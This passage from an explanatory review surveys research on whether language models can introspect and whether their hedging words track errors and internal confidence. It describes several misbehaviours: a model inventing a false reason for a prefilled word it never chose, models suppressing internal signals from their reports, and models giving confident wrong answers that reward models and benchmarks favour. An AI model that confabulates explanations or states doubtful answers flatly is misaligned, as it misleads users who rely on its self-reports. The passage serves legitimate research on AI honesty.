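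Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. Some interfaces let users write part of the model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the "bread" direction while the model was reading the original sentence. This made the model more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the direction after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect.

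So the model's answer depended partly on an earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the answer was false, because the model never chose the word. A self-report can depend on an internal state and still mislead the user, especially when the model adds an invented explanation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections best, but among the other models, more capable ones were not consistently better. Models with no post-training gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Lindsey also tested versions that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these detected more injections than the public versions, but others gave many false alarms.

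Refusal training may hide some of what models can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) in which researchers removed the directions linked to refusal from a model's activations. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Perhaps a model that has learned to refuse certain requests, or to deny having thoughts, also tends to answer "no" to Lindsey's question. Whatever the reason, how much a model reports depends heavily on post-training as well as on what it can detect.

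### Detecting that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues tested whether earlier evidence for introspection met their conditions. In one kind of experiment, researchers had given each sentence one of two labels, depending on how strongly it activated some direction in the model. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Models did well, apparently by reading their own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the network had processed them in context, and these did as well as the models or better. When they replaced the direction with an arbitrary one unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

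They found the same problem in a test of how models resolve conflicts between what they learned in training and a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only the names in a claim, such as "France" and "Rome" in the claim that the capital of France is Rome, predicted which of three groups the model's internal response belonged to. Its accuracy was 0.50 for one model and 0.57 for another. The models' own accuracy was 0.46 and 0.48. A model's original belief is probably stronger when the names are well known. So when a model correctly says that it relied on its memory and not on the user's document, it may simply be drawing on what it has learned about such topics.

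That objection doesn't apply to concept injection, where the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues instead asked what the models were detecting. They added "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, with a fair number of detections and few false alarms on normal trials. But both models also often reported injections on gaslight trials. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

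Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting anything unusual, rather than tampering specifically. They had no access to the Claude version that Lindsey tested, and they accept that training could probably teach models to distinguish tampering from other anomalies. A general signal of unusual processing could still be useful to someone reading an answer, but a strange prompt would also trigger it. It would probably miss errors that a model makes consistently and with high confidence, since the model's processing may look normal in those cases.

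*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tests whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. The experiments used 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama detected 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

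When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we might expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Three further tests suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate processes:

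- Lederman and Mahowald wrote the concept into the conversation before asking the question. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection never rose by more than 11.4 points at any layer.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it no longer affected the reply directly, Qwen detected about as many injections as before. But it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
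- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one setting, as if the injection needed time to pull the text towards the concept.

Their controls also show that part of the detection rate comes from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. Even in a setting where it did better on questions about itself, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the effect is real, because in such settings Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these claims.

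If models can detect errors in the same way, they might correctly detect that an answer contains an error but misidentify it. For example, a model that writes "I'm not certain about the date" could be responding to a real problem in a different part of the answer. A general hedge would then be more trustworthy than a specific one.

Models do better when they only have to say where a disturbance occurred. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine short sentences and added a vector to its activations during one of them. In the best setting, the model picked the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But the vector was four times the length of a typical activation, and accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers added it a few layers later. A probe could also find the altered sentence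 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, so the disturbance leaves an easily detected trace. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that success on this test may not carry over to judging how reliable an answer is.

### Ratings of mood

Injection experiments use artificial states, but tone would have to reflect states that arise in ordinary conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four such states, using probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was, without assuming that it experienced anything. They tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked for a rating, such as how happy the model was from 0 to 9. They left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation so that earlier ratings couldn't affect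 later ones.

Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' ratings of the same states rose. The ratings were also a poor guide to the state at any given turn. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the probe's average reading over the model's last reply before the rating question. Where the two had a clear positive relationship, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings.

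The ratings matched the probes better when the probes were read after the question, just as the model was about to answer. The probe then explained 13.6% of the variation, again in the cases with a clear positive relationship. But the question itself had shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations from its level at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so most of the shift probably had little to do with asking about feelings. A user who asks a model how it is doing may therefore learn more about the model's state as it answers than about its state during the work.

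Steering a state changed its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models did use the probed states to produce ratings. But a rating was more closely related to its own state's probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give 8. A finer comparison did find a slight preference for the right probe. The models' ratings of themselves also tended to rise and fall with their ratings of the user. Larger models were no better at matching their ratings to the right state, although the largest was small by current standards.

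The experiment gives more encouraging evidence about tone. To check the probes, Martorell and Bianchi steered each state up or down and showed pairs of replies to another model, which had to pick the one that better expressed, say, happiness. It was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, with a median of 82%. So the states affected the wording enough for a reader to notice, at least under steering. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate inner state. If so, the self-ratings look even worse, because they barely reflected the tone of what the models had just written.

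### Judgements about language

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested introspection on something they could measure exactly, the probability a model assigns to a sentence. They used pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they computed how much more probability the model assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer.

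A model's answers might match its own probabilities simply because both are usually right. Song and colleagues therefore compared models with near-identical ones, such as the same model trained again from a different random starting point. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-identical model.

They found no such advantage in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. A model's answers predicted a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models were accurate by both methods, so they had understood the questions. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

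This matters for hedging because the probabilities that Song and colleagues measured are the same kind of signal that researchers use to estimate internal confidence. When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may reassess the claim using its information about the subject, without using the probabilities behind its original answer. That can still be useful, but it would repeat any mistake caused by false information, and it wouldn't reveal that the model had been almost as likely to give a different answer.

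### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a more positive result than Song and colleagues, who tested models without any special training. Binder and colleagues asked each model how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second letter of its reply would be. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task.

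To check whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, researchers also trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap.

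Another result is more relevant to whether models can report doubt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts its own behaviour well, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". In a test like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between its predictions and its actual behaviour from 23.0 points to 8.7. A different model trained to predict Llama only reduced the gap to 21.3. Yet the training examples contained only the most likely answers, with no information about how often other answers would occur. A model with this ability could in principle hedge when its own answers would vary, without sampling them first.

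Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then identify a property of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but argue that it would not be second-order computation, because the model would be running its ordinary process, not representing that process. This distinction matters little for hedging. Song and colleagues object that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o may have done worse at predicting Llama simply because the two models are different.

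The ability was also narrow. Trained models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of their own replies. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Users would want to be warned about this kind of weakness, and an outside model could warn them just as well.

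### Doubt without a report, and reports without doubt

A model that fails these tests may still express its state in other ways. Lindsey describes a trial in which researchers injected the "ocean" direction into Claude. Claude said it detected no injected thought, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Its report was wrong, but a reader could have worked out the injected concept from the wording.

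*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar split between answers and confidence in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On some trials the researchers interfered with the model's activations, and on others they only pretended to. When they asked whether anything had changed, the model gave the same answer every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But it was less confident in that answer when they had interfered, and this confidence separated real from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. If such a drop in confidence also made the wording more hesitant, users could learn something from the tone that they couldn't learn from the answer. The signal is weak, though, and it comes from one small model and an artificial disturbance.

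In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and probes could still detect it where the answer was forming. When asked, the models didn't report the state more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After being trained to name the state, they did so without error, so the information had been available and the models had lacked only a link from the state to the report.

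A model can also register something internally without showing it in its words. Lederman and Mahowald found that when models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probabilities in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this shift towards "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise concludes that models process information about their internal states and, before answering, regulate how much of it they express. A model could therefore detect that an answer was unreliable and still word it confidently if training had favoured confident wording.

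Newer models may also be better at keeping internal states out of their text. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The concept became active in some layers of every model. In the older Claude 3 models it was still active in the final layer, just before the model chose its next word, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. This experiment used arbitrary words, so uncertainty may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, direct expression will warn users less reliably as models improve, unless developers train models to state their uncertainty.

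## How well hedging words match errors and internal confidence

Even if a model can detect its own uncertainty, users see only what it writes, and they seldom ask how sure it is. The hedges that matter most in practice are therefore the ones a model adds without being asked. Recent tests found these hedges more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but the difference is too small to help users much.

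### Hedges nobody asked for

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues counted unprompted hedges in five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked the models 142 factual questions in two versions and instructed them only to be accurate and concise. The clear version contained everything needed for an answer. The underspecified version left out the main person or thing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the second version has to guess which chief the user means, so a hedge would be appropriate.

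Two of the researchers sorted the answers by wording into three classes. "Hedged" answers used phrases such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" answers used words such as "definitely". All other answers counted as "qualified", including plain statements and answers with words such as "likely" or "generally". On answers that both researchers scored, their labels at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They reread their definitions, scored the wording again, and agreed on every answer.

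The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. The typical wrong answer was a plain statement, like the typical right answer. Sorting answers into hedged, plain and assertive distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Bayes' rule shows how much a hedge should worry a user. About 44.3% of the answers were wrong, so:

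P(wrong | hedge) = (0.247 × 0.443) / (0.247 × 0.443 + 0.111 × 0.557) ≈ 0.64

In 1,000 answers, 443 would be wrong and 557 right. Hedges would appear in 109 of the wrong answers and 62 of the right ones. So 109 of the 171 hedged answers (64%) would be wrong, compared with 334 of the 829 answers without a hedge (40%). Since 44% of all answers would be wrong, a hedge is a useful warning, but its absence makes an error only slightly less likely. A user who checked only the hedged answers would check 17% of all answers and find 25% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would find about 17% of the errors.

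These percentages depend on how often the model is wrong, and the questions here were unusually hard. Some came from a set designed to bring out common misconceptions, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. If a model hedged at the same rates but was wrong only 10% of the time, 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about 9% of its unhedged answers.

The underspecified questions are a good test because the models had an obvious reason for doubt. On 33.7% of them, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer, which warns the user better than a hedge would. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for clear questions. They hedged on 27.3% of these wrong answers, up from 22.3% for clear questions, but the difference could be due to chance. The share of right answers that were hedged doubled, from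 8.2% to 16.4%. The likelihood ratio therefore fell from 2.7 to 1.7, so a hedge was less informative when the models were guessing what the question meant. By the same calculation as before, an unhedged answer has a 35% chance of being wrong if the question is clear and a 49% chance if it is underspecified. Only 5.7% of the answers to underspecified questions began by stating what the model had assumed or noting that something was missing.

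Sadi and colleagues tested no commercial models, and they ran the models they did test with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Gemma 4 left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5% unhedged. Because the researchers counted "likely" as qualified, a reader who treats that word as a warning might do somewhat better or worse than these figures suggest.

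### Hedges compared with the model's own confidence

A model may fail to hedge a wrong answer because its internal confidence is high, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. It may also have low internal confidence that its wording doesn't reflect. To separate these cases, researchers compare hedges with the model's internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right.

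The standard method comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They score an answer as follows:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the answer

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording, as estimated by another language model. Confidence is the share of the model's other answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model writes that a politician was "probably" born in 1961. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and half of the model's other answers contradict that year, decisiveness is 0.7 and confidence is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

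Under this formula, a model that always sounds certain would score well if its internal confidence is usually high. The researchers therefore sorted answers into ten bins by internal confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then has an average gap of about 0.5 and scores about 0.5, as does a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

In 2024, OpenAI's and Google's models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their hedging matched their confidence when asked for a short, full answer. They didn't hedge at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped in a few cases. Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70, on questions about often obscure people and works, but it scored 0.59 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The models still hedged some claims they were confident about and stated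 uncertain ones flatly. In 2025, Eikema and colleagues described the same mismatch, even in strong models.

These scores depend on how people read hedges. A model might use "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is around 90%. Readers would take this as serious doubt, and the model would score badly. But if it used hedges consistently, they would still contain information about its confidence, and users or software could learn to translate them.

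### Whether models have a code of their own

Liu and Cohan tested for such a private code with a measure they call marker internal confidence, or MIC. For a marker E that appears in S of the model's sentences:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s), summed over the S sentences that contain E

If a model writes "perhaps" in four sentences, and its internal confidence in them is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the MIC of "perhaps" is 0.9. For hedging words to be a useful guide to confidence, each word's MIC must stay about the same across tasks, and different words must have clearly different MICs.

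They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, on subjects including obscure facts, school science and common misconceptions. Unlike Sadi and colleagues, they told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one marker per sentence. They counted a marker only if it appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

The markers were fairly stable within one task. When the researchers used a marker's MIC to predict the model's confidence in new sentences of the same kind, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied MICs from one task to another, the error rose to 0.12 to 0.29.

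In the open model Qwen3-32B, "likely" had a MIC of 0.63 on questions about obscure people and works, and 0.96 on school science. Even "possibly" had a MIC of 0.86 on the science questions, above the 0.66 for "probably" on the obscure facts. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" reflects in one subject would misread it in the other. In eight of the 13 models, a marker's MIC correlated at about 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the task. A hedge seems to largely reflect the model's usual confidence on that kind of question, and so adds little information about the particular answer.

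The MICs of different markers were also close together. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation averaged only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. On school science, Qwen3-32B was as confident in sentences with "presumably" as in sentences with no hedge (0.99 for both). GPT-5 was more confident when it wrote "most likely" (0.81) than when it didn't hedge (0.74).

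Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from task to task, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or higher, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan kept only sentences with a hedge, the correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models, including from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B was the clearest exception, rising from 0.68 to 0.80.

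For most of these models, then, the private code distinguishes little more than hedging from not hedging. Users can reasonably treat a hedge as a weak warning, but the choice between "probably" and "presumably" carries little information. The models did tend to use lower-confidence markers on wrong answers, and larger models had a few distinct levels of confidence within the narrow range. Larger models also used markers more consistently across tasks, but they didn't separate the markers from one another any better.

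Instructions can change how hedges sound without making the choice of word more informative. *MetaFaith* found that telling models they have excellent self-awareness makes their hedges, as people interpret them, match their internal confidence more closely. When Liu and Cohan gave four models this instruction, the MICs of different markers moved closer together in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, their relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

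All of this evidence uses agreement among repeated answers as its measure of confidence. Hedges might instead follow another internal signal, such as one that a probe could detect. If so, they would be better than these results suggest, but they should also predict errors well, and they did not in Sadi and colleagues' test.

### A separate control for sounding unsure

There is some evidence about why a model's wording can fail to match its internal confidence. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in the activations that controls how unsure a model sounds. They averaged the activations for questions that drew the least certain wording, then subtracted the average for questions that drew the most certain. Steering the models along this direction made their answers sound less sure, and steering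 the opposite way made them sound surer. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

If this control followed the model's internal uncertainty, answers would sound less sure as that uncertainty rose. Ji and colleagues compared how unsure answers sounded with their semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.34 in three small models and 0.60 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, and 0.6 means about 36%.

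Refusals lower these correlations even when the model is behaving well. The researchers counted "I don't know" as very uncertain wording, and hedged answers that weren't refusals were rare. A model that refuses a question every time therefore has very uncertain wording but a semantic entropy near zero. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.05 on a set where it refused 43% of the questions, and 0.59 on the set where it refused 5%.

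The mismatch between wording and internal confidence can help identify errors. Many of the wrong answers had high semantic entropy but confident wording. A classifier that used both measures beat semantic entropy alone in all nine combinations of model and question set, although the gain was sometimes less than a point of AUROC. Some of the gain probably comes from refusals, because the researchers counted them as non-errors.

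Ji and colleagues then steered the model along the direction for doubtful wording when semantic entropy was high but the wording was confident, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with a confidently wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. About two-thirds of this drop came from questions the model now refused to answer. Only 3.4 of the 10.1 points came from wrong answers it now worded with doubt. The share of right answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. Steering in a random direction also reduced confident errors, but by less, especially on the two harder sets of questions.

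These models have internal uncertainty and an internal control over how much they hedge, but without intervention the two are only loosely connected. We would expect this if the control mostly follows something else, such as how people usually phrase answers to a certain kind of question.

### Hedging as a habit of the training text

Pretraining could in principle teach a model to hedge when it is unsure, as people do when guessing. But people also hedge out of politeness or convention, and a model learns those hedges too.

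Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this on a model that they trained from scratch only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century, with no post-training. They first checked whether the model could tell real history from invented by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Its average perplexity was 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones, so the model's probabilities reflected the difference.

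The model expressed doubt more often in its answers to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than in its answers to unfamiliar ones, such as questions about the internet (3.5%). Chen and colleagues explain this by the conventions of the old texts, in which officials often begin an answer with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident reply. The model copied the formula when a question resembled the old texts. For other questions it had no formula to copy, and it made things up in the same assured style.

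The researchers call the reversal only suggestive because the percentages come from seven stages of a single training run, so they aren't independent. Comparisons with other models support a weaker conclusion, that pretraining alone doesn't reliably produce informative hedges. GPT-2 XL, an English model that OpenAI released in 2019, hedged in 2.7% of its answers to familiar questions and 4.7% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Hedging more on unfamiliar questions is useful, but the difference could easily be chance. The model also completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, almost never hedged on either kind of question, which fits the impersonal style of an encyclopedia.

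Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. Their evidence is too limited to support this claim. The English test had only 30 questions and the Japanese tests had ten each, and the researchers counted hedges by searching for set phrases. The largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a larger one may learn subtler links between uncertainty and wording. The three languages also differ in many ways besides their hedging conventions.

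Still, the same worry applies to modern assistants. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) says the main weakness of all methods that rely on a model's stated confidence is that this confidence may reflect a learned style of communication and not what the model knows. This would also explain why Qwen3-32B's "likely" means something different in each subject, if each subject has its own writing style.

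### Turning known numbers into words

Another possibility is that models know how confident they are but are bad at putting it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests only the choice of words, by giving models the numbers. Nine models each received 100 probability estimates for events such as a flood or a patient having cancer. For each estimate, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers scored how reliably stronger phrases went with higher numbers. A perfect score was 1, and models lost points for phrases they never used.

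GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood. It chose the same phrase every time for the same input, and its choices were close to the meanings experts give these phrases. The other models scored between poor and fair, with Qwen3-32B next at 0.78. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Giving them the most likely value and a measure of the spread didn't improve their scores, so the difficulty wasn't in calculating those values.

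The certainty test may be harsher than it looks, because even the widest sets of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A model could reasonably call all of them "somewhat certain". When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The likelihood result matters more for hedging, because a hedge on a factual answer describes how likely the answer is to be right. At least one strong model can match words to probabilities almost perfectly when given the probability. If that model still hedges poorly in ordinary use, it probably understands the hedging words but fails to use its internal confidence when choosing them. Smaller models seem to have trouble with both.

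### Words compared with percentages

When a model writes "I'm 70% sure", readers don't have to interpret a word like "probably". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared words and percentages directly in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* To put hedges on the same scale as percentages, they paid people to rate how confident sentences such as "I guess the answer is ..." sounded, from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same sentences.

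The table gives their results for two OpenAI models on three sets of factual questions. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, NQ-Open consists of real search queries, and PopQA covers people and works of varying fame. Each cell shows the AUROC (higher is better), then the calibration error (lower is better).

| Model and questions | Unprompted wording | Wording when told to hedge | Stated percentage |
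|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini, NQ-Open | 0.54 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.32 |
| GPT-5-mini, PopQA | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.63 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.24 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.31 |

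Percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as words did in every row, and much better in some. GPT-5-mini's unprompted wording on search queries was close to useless, at 0.54, while its percentages reached 0.74. These unprompted results broadly match those of Sadi and colleagues, who used a different set of models and scored hedges differently.

The order is partly reversed for calibration. On NQ-Open and PopQA, wording had a lower calibration error than percentages in both models, particularly when the models had been told to hedge. This may be because hedging brings a model's average expressed confidence closer to its accuracy, which can improve calibration without improving AUROC. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor AUROC. If a model states 90% when it is right 70% of the time, software can adjust the number afterwards, but no adjustment can separate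 a right answer from a wrong one when both say "probably".

Tao and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yona and colleagues, because they find that a well-designed prompt makes hedges competitive with other measures. Their prompt followed the earlier one in telling models to hedge when uncertain. But Yona's team checked the hedges against the model's internal confidence, while Tao's checked them against the right answers, and a hedge can do well on one test and badly on the other. For instance, a model might hedge whenever a question looks obscure, even if its repeated answers never vary. Its hedges could then warn of errors fairly well but misrepresent its internal confidence.

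Tao's AUROC figures also give credit for refusals, because a reply such as "I don't know" counts as zero confidence. The calibration error leaves such replies out. GPT-5-mini gets only about a fifth of the SimpleQA questions right, and refusals may partly explain why its wording does so much better there than on the other two sets. If so, much of the useful information comes from the refusals, and the AUROC of 0.76 overstates how informative the hedges are when the model does answer.

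Confidence percentages also have weaknesses. Users rarely ask for them, and in the tests of newer models from six labs, the models gave high percentages for most of their wrong answers.

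## How training changes hedging

Post-training could teach a model to hedge when it is unsure, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, and the people and programs that grade answers tend to give hedged ones lower scores. Several newer methods try to restore the link between a model's wording and its uncertainty. Some tie the wording to the model's internal confidence, and others to whether the answer is right.

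### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. It should guess even if its chance is only 1%. But if each wrong answer loses a point, guessing with a 30% chance earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" is the better reply.

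With a penalty of L points for an error, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. For the question with a 30% chance, declining is better if the penalty is above 0.43.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading models on accuracy is one reason they keep inventing facts. (An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.) They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8%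 wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

Benchmark scores influence which models and techniques developers keep. To show this, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors in every model but cut accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score by 7 to 23 points.

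The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. Stating the rule wasn't enough without the safeguard. When the question said that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models without it scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

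This argument applies more to "I don't know" than to hedges. A grader that checks only for the right answer gives "I think it was 1932" the same mark as "It was 1932". Accuracy grading therefore discourages declining to answer but neither rewards nor penalises hedging, so it doesn't train models to reserve hedges for doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sorts replies only into right, wrong and declined, and would need extending to cover phrases such as "I would guess".

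### Raters who mark hedges down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another part of post-training, creates the pressure against hedges themselves. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training makes the assistant's answers score higher with the reward model. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower, and the assistant learns to avoid hedging.

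In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a phrase that strengthened the claim 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In the human preference data, raters also chose hedged answers less often, though they had no particular liking for emphatic certainty. The study also found that models trained on human feedback used more strengthening phrases than hedges, while models without that training used more hedges. The high score for plain statements is consistent with the plainly stated wrong answers that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found in newer models.

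More recent reward models have the same bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a competent reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. Every reward model in the study significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. In the earlier formula for when hedging increases reward, this means the bonus for a confident tone is positive even when the answer is wrong.

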